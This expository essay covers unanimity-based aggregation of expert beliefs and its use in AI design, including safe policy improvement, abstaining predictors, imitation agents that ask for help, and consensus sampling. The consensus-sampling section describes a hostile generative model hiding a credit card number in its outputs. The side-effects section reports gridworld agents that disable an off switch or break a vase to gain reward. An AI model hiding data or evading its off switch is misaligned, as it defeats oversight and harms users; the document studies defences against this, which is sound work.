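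Mongin does not assume that anyone is irrational. Each duellist may have a defensible forecast, and the difficulty arises only when the observer combines their forecasts. Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even if people voted strategically, but that doesn't mean they all preferred the result.

The experts who approve projects A and B together also have different reasons, but in this case the government would favour doing both under either expert's probability distribution or any average of the two.

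### Why a single social prior fails

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995, 1998) proved that spurious unanimity is a general problem. Suppose every member of a group is a Bayesian, the group must act like one too, and each member has a preference between some two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between. The group can then satisfy the Pareto principle only if all the members whose utilities it gives weight to have the same prior. If all the members' priors differ, it can satisfy the principle only by adopting one member's preferences.

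Suppose that only one councillor cares whether the city builds a park, and she puts the probability of a budget surplus at 0.8. She prefers a plan that builds the park if there is a surplus to one that builds it with a known probability of 0.7. Everyone else is indifferent, so the council must find the first plan at least as good. If the council gives her utility any weight, its own probability of a surplus must then be at least 0.7. Varying the known probability shows that it must be exactly 0.8. If another councillor is the only one who cares about a library, and he puts the probability of a surplus at 0.3, the same argument requires the council to use 0.3. The council can't use both probabilities, so it must give no weight to the utility of one of the two councillors.

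Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this result by restricting the Pareto principle to options whose outcomes depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They require society to be indifferent between two such options if every member is. They prove that this holds exactly when society's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probability is a linear combination of the members' probabilities. With equal weights, society then no longer favours the duel, because the average utility is −2 whoever wins. They note that Howard Raiffa made a similar point about experts in 1968. All the experts may prefer one option even though another is better under their average utilities and probabilities, and Raiffa thought the group should use the averages.

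*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even an agreed probability can be misleading if experts have different evidence. Suppose there are three states. One expert has ruled out state 3, the other has ruled out state 1, and each considers the remaining two equally likely. Both give state 2 a probability of 0.5, so both approve a bet that loses 0.8 in state 2 and wins 1 otherwise. If they shared their evidence, they would know that state 2 is the true state and the bet loses. Bewley's procedure would also approve this bet, so the experts should share their evidence before the government uses their forecasts.

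### The robust Pareto principle

A group that can have several priors is in a better position. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, assume that each member i has a utility function u_i and a set of priors P_i, and follows the unanimity rule. The group has its own utility function u₀ and set P₀ and follows the same rule. Their robust version of the Pareto principle requires the group to find f at least as good as g if every member does so under all of their own priors. With tastes as varied as in the council example, this holds if and only if

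u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, and every prior in P₀ belongs to P_i for each member i with θ_i > 0.

The weights θ_i are zero or positive, with at least one positive, and γ is a constant. The group therefore adds up its members' weighted utilities and uses only priors that every member with positive weight accepts. As in the park argument, if the group had a prior outside the first councillor's set, some plan involving only the park would be good for her under all her priors but bad for the group under that prior.

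Danan and colleagues imagine that the French government puts the probability of 4°C of global warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government between 40% and 60%. The European Commission must then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, no probability would be acceptable to both governments, and the Commission could satisfy the principle only by ignoring one of them.

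For such cases they propose a weaker principle that applies only when the members' utilities agree, up to a choice of zero and unit, about all the outcomes involved. It does not apply to the duel, because the two men rank the outcomes in opposite ways. The group must still add up its members' utilities, but each of its priors only has to be a weighted average of priors that members accept. The Commission can then use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, whether the French range ends at 50% or at 30%.

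The choice of principle affects how much inertia the group has. Suppose a flood barrier would raise each government's utility by 2 if warming reaches 4°C and lower it by 1 if it does not. If p is the probability that warming reaches 4°C, the barrier's expected utility is 3p − 1.

| Probabilities of 4°C | Expected utility of the barrier | Decision if the default is no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| French: 10% to 50% | −0.7 to 0.5 | do not build |
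| British: 40% to 60% | 0.2 to 0.8 | build |
| Accepted by both: 40% to 50% | 0.2 to 0.5 | build |
| Accepted by either, with averages: 10% to 60% | −0.7 to 0.8 | do not build |

If the Commission uses only the shared probabilities, it builds a barrier that France alone would not build. Using the overlap is sensible if the ranges differ because each government has sound but partial evidence, since the overlap then combines what they know. If one government may be mistaken, the wider range is safer, because the truth could lie outside the overlap.

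Using only shared priors also rewards overconfidence. If one member is certain that the probability is exactly 45%, the group must adopt 45% or ignore that member. Overlapping ranges may also not be enough when members find some priors more plausible than others. Nakamura studies members who follow Faro's rule, which tolerates larger expected losses under less plausible priors. He proves that a group can satisfy the Pareto principle and give everyone positive weight only if there is a prior that they all consider most plausible. If France considers 42% most plausible and Britain 43%, the Commission has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise.

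### Ruling out bets between members

Other economists keep the Pareto principle for people with different tastes but add a test to exclude agreements like the duel. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is acceptable because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They require that everyone prefer the change and that there be a single probability distribution under which everyone would prefer it, even if nobody holds that distribution.

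Danan and colleagues compare this test with two others. Gayer and colleagues (2014) require everyone affected to gain under each person's beliefs, not just their own. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) evaluate total welfare under every weighted average of the members' beliefs.

An invented joint venture shows how the tests differ. The first partner gains 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2. He gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, so he expects to gain 0.6. The second partner loses 1 in state 1 and gains 3 in state 2. She gives state 1 a probability of 0.3, so she expects to gain 1.8.

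| Test | Duel | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Each gains by their own probability | passes | passes |
| Both gain under some single probability | fails | passes |
| Both gain under each person's probability | fails | fails |
| Total utility rises under every probability between theirs | fails | passes |

Any probability of state 1 between 0.5 and 0.75 would justify the venture for both partners. The venture fails Gayer and colleagues' test because his expected loss is 0.4 under her probability and hers is 0.2 under his. Their total gain is 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the expected total is positive under every probability in question. The last test therefore allows the venture, even though one partner may turn out to have accepted a bad deal. That test's result also depends on how much weight each partner's utility gets, here assumed equal.

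When the members' sets of priors overlap, the no-betting test adds nothing to robust Pareto dominance, because any prior in the overlap justifies everyone's preference. Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion gives the group the largest set of priors that Danan and colleagues' weaker principle allows. When the experts all use the government's utilities, this criterion is the same as the procedure applied to the three experts above.

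### Respecting withheld judgement

The Pareto principle has no effect when some members favour a change and the rest cannot decide. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) think in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that such hesitation should count. Under their *Pareto\** principle, if no member finds f at least as good as g, the group must not either. For Bayesians this is nearly the same as the ordinary principle, but people with several priors may fail to find f at least as good either because they prefer g or because they cannot compare the two.

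The new principle leads to a worse impossibility than the old one. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, give state A a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The status quo pays both of them 0. A reform pays Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and pays Bob the reverse. Ann and Bob each expect between −50 and 10 from the reform, so neither finds the status quo at least as good. But their average utility is −20 in both states. A society that gave them equal weight would prefer the status quo under any prior, which Pareto\* forbids.

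Ann and Bob have identical sets of priors, but their agreement is still spurious, because Ann's doubt about the status quo comes from priors near 0.8 and Bob's comes from priors near 0.2. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes are sufficiently varied, Pareto\* allows society to give weight to several people only if they all share a single prior. Otherwise one person's utility must determine society's.

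If the principle applies only where tastes agree, it becomes useful for expert advice. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B. Ann puts the probability of state A between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so Ann cannot decide and Bob is against the reform. The weaker principle of Danan and colleagues allows society to use 0.8 as its only prior and adopt the reform. The restricted Pareto\* principle rules this out. It requires society's set to contain a weighted average of any priors we choose, one from each member's set. If we choose 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, society's set must include a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the reform has negative expected utility at every probability in that range.

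The two restricted principles together put limits on the European Commission's range:

| French range | British range | The Commission's range must lie within | and must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 40% to 60% | 10% to 60% | everything from 40% to 50% |
| 10% to 30% | 40% to 60% | 10% to 60% | at least one value from 30% to 40% |

Bewley's procedure satisfies both principles because it uses the widest possible range. A narrower option is to average the two ranges, which gives 25% to 55% for the first row with equal weights. If all members have the same set of priors, the two principles require society to use exactly that set.

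The impossibility disappears if people know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each person a set of utility functions instead of a set of priors. They assume that all of these utility functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way. Pareto\* then requires that, whichever utility function is picked from each person's set, society's set must contain a weighted sum of those picked. No single person has to determine society's preferences. A committee whose members disagree about values but accept the same forecasts can therefore respect hesitation more easily than one whose members are also unsure of the forecasts.

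### Does every expert have a veto?

Under Bewley's procedure, one pessimist can stop a project that everyone else supports, and one optimist can keep a failing project going. Anyone who controls the panel's membership can also block change by adding an extreme forecaster.

This power comes from inertia, since the unanimity rule alone would let the government either start the project or not. Danan and colleagues suggest that it choose between undominated policies by deciding how cautious to be. It would value each policy f at

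α(f) × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility of f)

where α(f) is between 0 and 1 and a higher number means more caution. They prove that every transitive way of completing the group's ranking has this form if it also satisfies a mild continuity condition. The project is worth between −0.1 and 0.6, so with the same α for every policy, the government starts it unless α is at least 6/7. Someone who defends the status quo would therefore have to defend a very high degree of caution. The cost, as Kurata and Nakamura point out, is that a complete ranking cannot fully respect withheld judgement, because it ranks options that every member finds incomparable.

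The government can also limit how much it trusts any one expert. In *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (2011), Crès, Gilboa and Vieille study experts and a decision maker who share a utility function and all follow maxmin. Under a Pareto condition, the decision maker's priors are weighted averages of the experts' priors, using every set of weights in some collection. The government could use the same method with the unanimity rule. If it never gives an expert more than half the weight, its lowest probability of success is the average of 0.45 and 0.7, or 0.575. The project is worth at least 0.15, so the government starts it. The third expert can block it only if the government allows that expert a weight of 0.8 or more.

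Without limits on the weights, every approved change is guaranteed to raise true expected utility as long as one expert is right. Limiting the weights removes this guarantee. If the third expert is right, a government that limits the weights starts a project with an expected loss of 0.1.

Majority voting is another way to remove the veto. Nakamura and Yanagita suggest combining expert opinions with their generalised Bewley preferences, under which the group makes a change if every prior in at least one of several sets supports it. If each pair of the three experts has a set containing their forecasts, any two experts can approve a change. Every two of these sets share an expert, so the rule satisfies the paper's weaker form of transitivity, but it can still produce cycles. Suppose each expert is almost certain of a different state, and three policies pay (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2)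 across the three states. A majority prefers the first policy to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first.

The same problem arises if a committee counts hesitation as consent, adopting any change that one member prefers and no other member considers worse. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, shows that a Pareto principle with "not worse" in place of "at least as good" leads to cycles when some options are incomparable. In the illustration below, two members give state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and each policy gives each member a separate payoff.

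| Policy | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| W | (10, 0) | (0, 9) |
| X | (0, 9) | (0, 10) |
| Y | (0, 10) | (9, 0) |
| Z | (9, 0) | (10, 0) |

The second member prefers X to W, and the first cannot compare the two. The first member prefers Y to X, and the second cannot compare them. The same pattern continues from Y to Z and from Z back to W, so the committee could keep changing policy forever. Under Bewley's procedure, the committee makes none of these changes.

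These replies weaken the veto but don't justify favouring a policy merely because it exists. Two governments with the same experts could keep opposite policies indefinitely, and no expert's forecast would explain the difference. A group can reduce the influence of history by choosing its default deliberately. If a law ends the project after five years unless the government renews it, ending it becomes the default, and supporters have to persuade every expert that it should continue. The law transfers the veto from the experts who support the project to those who oppose it, so the group needs a reason for preferring one kind of mistake to the other.

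## Building an AI agent that leaves its default only when its models agree

An engineer can give a computer program the same procedure by using a set of models in place of the experts. The program also needs a default *policy*, a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation it might meet. Each model describes how the world responds to the program's actions, which determines an expected total reward, or *return*, for every policy. The models correspond to Bewley's priors, and the default policy corresponds to the status quo. The program adopts a new policy only if that policy has a higher return than the default in every model.

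### Comparing gains instead of returns

Suppose a program orders stock for a shop, and three models of customer demand fit the sales records about equally well. The table gives invented returns for the default ordering policy and a new one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| New policy | 14 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Gain from switching | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

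The unanimity rule keeps the default, because switching loses 0.5 if Model C is right. Maxmin switches because it compares the new policy's worst return, in Model C, with the default's worst return, in Model B, even though only one of those models can be right. A Bayesian who weights the models equally also switches, for an average gain of 1.5. She would keep the default only if she instead gave Model C a weight of at least two thirds.

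If several policies pass the test, the program needs a way to choose among them. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proposed choosing the policy π that maximises

min over ξ in Ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

where Ξ is the set of models, ρ(π, ξ) is the return of π in model ξ, and π_B is the default, or *baseline*, policy. The default always scores zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the default in every model. If the true model is in the set, the policy is therefore at least as good in reality. The formula is the anchored rule from the section on menus, with models in place of priors, though Petrik and colleagues do not cite Bewley.

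Sometimes only a random mixture of policies passes. Suppose another ordering policy would return 9.5, 9 and 10.5 in the three models, for gains of −0.5, 1 and 1.5. Neither new policy passes alone, but a program that tosses a coin to choose between them gains 1.75, 1 and 0.5 on average. Petrik and colleagues prove that a program that never randomizes can miss every such improvement.

They also criticise the usual safety test, which accepts a new policy only if its lowest return exceeds the default's highest. In one of their examples, the new policy returns 11 in one model and −9 in the other, while the default returns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both models but fails the test because −9 is less than 10. This test is interval dominance again, and the default would fail it even against itself.

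To build the set of models, they start from recorded data. For each situation and action, they estimate the probabilities of what happens next, and the set contains every model whose probabilities are close enough to the estimates. With N observations of an action in a given situation, the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities add up to at most

√[(2/N) × log(|X| × |A| × 2^|X| / δ)]

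where |X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. This holds for all situations and actions at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The requirement is demanding. With 25 situations, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, keeping the total difference below 0.2 takes about 1,250 observations of every action in every situation.

Finding the best policy by the formula is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that assumes the data show exactly what happens when the program follows the default. The default's return is then the same in every model, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The problem reduces to maxmin, which computers can solve quickly. The two rules accept the same changes from a sure status quo, as in the opening example.

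Petrik and colleagues tested the shortcut on a simulated website and on trading electricity with a battery. When data were scarce, it improved on the default more than three other methods did on the website problem, and it did best in most of the battery tests. A program that treated its estimated model as exact sometimes did much worse than the default. The shortcut is weak with defaults that try every action now and then, because it then treats the estimates for all actions as exact and ignores the uncertainty it was meant to handle.

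### Copying the default where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, made that criticism and developed a simpler method. They consider a program that has to learn from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. Their ideal policy must be at most a small amount ζ worse than the default in every plausible model. Among the policies that meet this condition, it has the highest return in the best-fitting model. This is Ortoleva's rule with models in place of priors and the allowance ζ added.

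The SPIBB algorithm counts how often each action appears in the data for each situation, rather than checking the models one by one. If an action appears fewer times than a threshold, SPIBB gives it the same probability as the default does. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. The table shows an invented situation with a threshold of 10.

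| Action | Observations | Estimated value | Default | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Action A looks best, but three observations are too few to justify choosing it more often. The looser variant can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it, so it stops choosing D.

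Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is at most ζ worse than the default. The bound ζ shrinks slowly as the threshold rises. Their main test used a five-by-five grid in which the program earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner, and a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. With δ = 0.05, the part of ζ that comes from limited data falls to 0.1 only at a threshold of about 33 million observations. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, which are too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, so the evidence for using them comes from the test results.

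The default policy in the grid had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a return of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records, trained a policy on each, and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary learning beat the default on average but sometimes failed badly, because the default rarely tried some actions and one or two lucky outcomes made them look excellent. Both versions of SPIBB stayed at or above the default even in the worst runs, except that the stricter one fell slightly below it with very little data and a low threshold.

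A maxmin learner did worse than an ordinary learner. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never went to the goal, because moving towards the goal looked risky in the worst model. The default took the same risk, but maxmin did not take this into account. Comparing each policy with the default avoids this mistake.

In randomly generated problems, how much caution helped depended on how good the default was. When the default was close to the best policy, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the default was poor, ordinary learning easily improved on it, and SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data. In a simulated helicopter task, a neural network version of SPIBB did better than the default on average, while the standard network did worse.

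Laroche and colleagues found that the looser variant, which has no safety guarantee, usually did better than the original. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes reported a further gain in safety and average return. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) deals with programs that must infer the default policy from the records.

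SPIBB uses the amount of data as a substitute for agreement between models, but models can agree about an action even when there is little data on it. If every plausible model ranked such an action, A, above the others, Bewley's rule would allow the program to choose A more often than the default does, but SPIBB would not. The program would still gather some new data about A, because the default takes that action a tenth of the time. But if the default never takes an action and the records contain little about it, a program using SPIBB never takes it either and learns no more about it, like the farmer who never tries the new seed.

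### Answering only when every consistent model agrees

Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as a "knows-what-it-knows" algorithm, after a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008. Such an algorithm can output "don't know" instead of guessing. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) presents one that translates questions into database queries. It translates a new question only if all the translation rules that reproduce all its training examples give the same translation. Otherwise it outputs "don't know".

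Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", each with its correct query. The program can then translate "area of Ohio", which it has never seen. If it takes the words of "cities in Ohio", removes those of "cities in Iowa" and adds those of "area of Iowa", it gets exactly the new question. The same steps applied to the queries give the translation, and every rule that fits the examples must produce it. Those rules give different translations of "area" by itself, because either "area" or "of" could carry the meaning, so the program answers "don't know".

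The program proves that a translation is right by reproducing the question from its examples. This method closely resembles the dual calculation with a person's own prices in the section on choosing priors.

Khani and colleagues show that the program needs to check only two rules, even if there are infinitely many, as long as it picks them at random in the right way. If the two give the same translation, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

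If the true rule is among those the program considers, every answer it gives is correct, even if an adversary picks the questions. No other program with the same guarantee could answer more questions. Khani and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It made no mistakes and translated 59% of the test questions completely, although real language did not quite fit the method's assumptions. The best system of the time had 91.1% precision and recall but could not guarantee that any single answer was correct.

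This kind of unanimity is stricter than Bewley's, because the models have to agree on the prediction itself. Suppose one demand model predicts sales of 40 and another predicts 60. A predictor that requires unanimity would give no forecast. But if ordering 40 is more profitable than ordering 20 in both models, Bewley's rule ranks ordering 40 above ordering 20. An engineer who needs decisions rather than forecasts should therefore compare the payoffs of the available acts, and can ignore disagreements that don't affect their ranking.

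The designer also has to decide what happens after the program answers "don't know." Khani and colleagues suggest that in critical applications a person could handle those questions.

### Asking a person when the models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) made asking a person part of the agent's policy. Their agent imitates a human demonstrator. It starts with many models of how she chooses and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees her act. At each step it ranks the models by weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, it keeps more models.

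The agent then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the probability left over. Suppose there are two actions and three models, which assign the first action probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If all three models assigned the first action 0.6, the agent would never ask, since it would already know how often the demonstrator takes each action.

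Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves for good if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left. About 12,300 steps per run required a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 487 of them, or 4%.

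If the demonstrator's true policy is among the models and has a starting weight of w, the probability that the agent never drops it is at least 1 − α/w. In the restaurant example, with equal starting weights, the probability of dropping it is at most about 5 in a billion. As long as the agent keeps the true policy, it comes to act like the demonstrator, and events that would have been extremely unlikely under her control remain unlikely under the agent's. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world resets after each attempt, but this one also covers settings without resets, such as driving a car that can't be replaced after a crash.

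The theorem on how often the agent asks is much weaker. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the agent's lifetime, and the bound contains 1/α³. For the restaurant example the bound is about 2 × 10^50, so it shows that requests eventually become rare but gives no useful estimate of their number. Lowering α makes the agent safer but increases the bound. Cohen and colleagues also admit that a realistic set of models may not contain the demonstrator's true policy, and that they have no general method for choosing α.

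An agent can also ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, not only when its models disagree. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives more weight to policies that have matched its human mentor's past answers, and uses these weights to pick a policy, which proposes an action. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if that situation is too different from the present one. It also asks at random from time to time so that it keeps learning.

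In Plaut and colleagues' model, each step carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent aims to get through all the steps about as safely as its mentor would. They first prove that no agent can do this in general if it asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps. An opponent can divide the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The agent never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over enough steps the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

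They then show that, under two conditions, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero as the number of steps grows. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary trial and error if mistakes were harmless. Second, an action the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action she would choose there.

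This can take a long time. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent runs for T steps, the number of requests grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask on about 10% of them when n is 1 and about 72% when n is 10. The theorem is about the long run, and a practical agent would need a better way of judging which situations are alike.

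Testing for unfamiliarity and testing for disagreement can lead an agent to different decisions. Models that learned from the same records may make the same prediction about a situation unlike anything in them. An agent that holds back only when its models disagree would then act, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask. In a familiar situation, the models may disagree if the records support two explanations equally well. An engineer can use both tests, but the agent will then ask more often.

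### Consensus sampling for generative models

Programs that generate text, code or images can produce harmful outputs that may look harmless. Code can contain a hidden security flaw, and an image can encode a stolen credit card number, in ways that no inspection of the output can reliably detect. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) use several models and release an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. The method doesn't require a definition of harm, but it requires knowing how likely each model was to produce a given output.

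Suppose there are k models, of which at least s are safe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and have it generate a candidate output.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

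With three models and s = 2, a candidate to which the models give probabilities of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 passes with probability 0.035/0.04, or 87.5%. If one model hides a secret in a candidate, it may give that candidate a probability of 0.3 when the others give it 0.0001 and 0.0002. The candidate then passes about 0.15% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probability of producing a harmful output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models, whatever the other models do. If two of three models each produce a harmful output once in a million requests, then with R = 10 the algorithm produces one at most once in 100,000.

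This guarantee requires the algorithm to sometimes abstain, giving no output. The probability of abstaining depends on the *overlap* between the safe models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues show that no other method can improve on this trade-off in every respect.

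The number s sets how much agreement the algorithm requires. With s = 1, a candidate's chance of acceptance depends on the lowest probability that any model gives it. This setting is the closest to Bewley's rule, and it has the same weakness as the expert panel, because a single hostile model can make the algorithm abstain every time. With s = k, the algorithm always accepts its first candidate, so one hostile model out of three controls a third of the outputs. A setting in between works like a committee that ignores a limited number of vetoes.

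This likeness to Bewley's theory is an interpretation. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues mention him in their reviews of related work, and Laroche, Khani and Plaut, with their co-authors, do not cite him. All of these researchers draw instead on robust statistics, learning theory and fault-tolerant computing, in which engineers build reliable systems from parts that may fail.

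Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third, hostile source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its picture. Choosing a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never released one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, these results are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The hostile source was also easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues present the test only as a sanity check.

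When the output is a long text, two harmless language models may phrase the same answer so differently that their outputs barely overlap, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. Overlap is larger when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no question or a chemical formula. The method therefore suits an agent that chooses from a short list of actions better than one that writes freely. However, the guarantee covers one request at a time, so small risks add up over a long task. Extending the method to agents that take many steps remains an open problem.

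*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less often. The new method, reliable consensus sampling, stores the rejected candidates. In one version, after R rejections the program tosses a coin, and either abstains or returns one of the stored candidates that came closest to acceptance. This replaces half of the abstentions, which were the safe default, with outputs that the models did not sufficiently agree on. Suppose there are three models and one round, and one model always produces a harmful output that the others never would. The original algorithm never releases that output, but the modified version releases it a sixth of the time, because that model supplies the only candidate in a third of cases and the coin toss releases it in half of those. Extra rounds reduce this risk if the safe models' outputs overlap, since their candidates will usually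 come closer to acceptance.

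## Checking an AI agent's default, model set and losses from inaction

The guarantees in the previous section require an acceptable default policy and a set of models that includes the true one. An engineer inspecting such an agent should check both conditions, measure how often it refuses to act, and find out who can change its default or its models.

### Is the default safe?

A harmful default weakens the unanimity rule, because almost any policy can beat that default. Suppose a self-driving car is on a winding road. Doing nothing leads to a crash, worth −100 in both of the car's models. Following the road is worth 0 in both, and overtaking is worth 5 in one and −40 in the other. The rule allows overtaking if the default is doing nothing, but not if the default is following the road, which is better in the second model.

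*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar car example to criticise inaction as a baseline. At each step, its agents receive the task reward minus β·d, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state and β sets the weight of this penalty. They do not follow the unanimity rule. If doing nothing would crash the car, an agent measured against inaction gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

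They compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it, and *inaction* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. *Stepwise inaction*, which they credit to Turner and colleagues, is the world if the agent had skipped only its last action. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. In a third, the agent can disable an off switch.

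| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi off the belt under two of three penalty measures | saves the vase | leaves the switch alone |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi alone | in most versions, saves the vase, then puts it back to break | disables the switch in some versions |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase | not tested |

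An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline tries to prevent changes it did not cause. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase collects its reward and then breaks the vase, because the vase would have broken without it. Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, avoids both problems, but the agent has to project the effects of both options into the future or it will miss delayed harm.

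Attainable utility preservation (Turner and colleagues, 2020) penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the penalty's weight during use, with a guarantee on how often the agent breaks its limits. Other recent designs still need someone to choose the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction as its baseline, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against an action the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy.

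An existing policy is often a sensible default because its results have been recorded, but the agent will repeat the policy's mistakes until every model favours a correction. The default could also be a human's choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the baseline.

Delegation works as a default only while someone is available to answer. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests backed up and the delays added to the congestion. Waiting may be safe for one car but still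 be harmful when a whole fleet does it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, said some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. A defender of default-keeping agents could conclude that, in general, the default should be a competent policy, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest this, but note that a baseline of this kind that suits every task is hard to define. Their agents could also simulate the results of inaction perfectly, which a real agent cannot do. Tests with imperfect forecasts of the default's results would therefore be more informative.

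### Can all the models be wrong together?

Suppose the shop in the previous section fitted all its demand models before a rival opened across the street. A larger order may look better under every model even though the shop can no longer sell it. If actual sales keep falling outside every model's forecast, the engineer can detect this fault, suspend changes and widen the set of models. Similarly, when training data may contain errors, Khani and colleagues' program keeps every translation rule that would fit the data after a limited number of corrections. The program remains reliable if the limit is high enough, but the larger set of rules will give the same answer to fewer questions.

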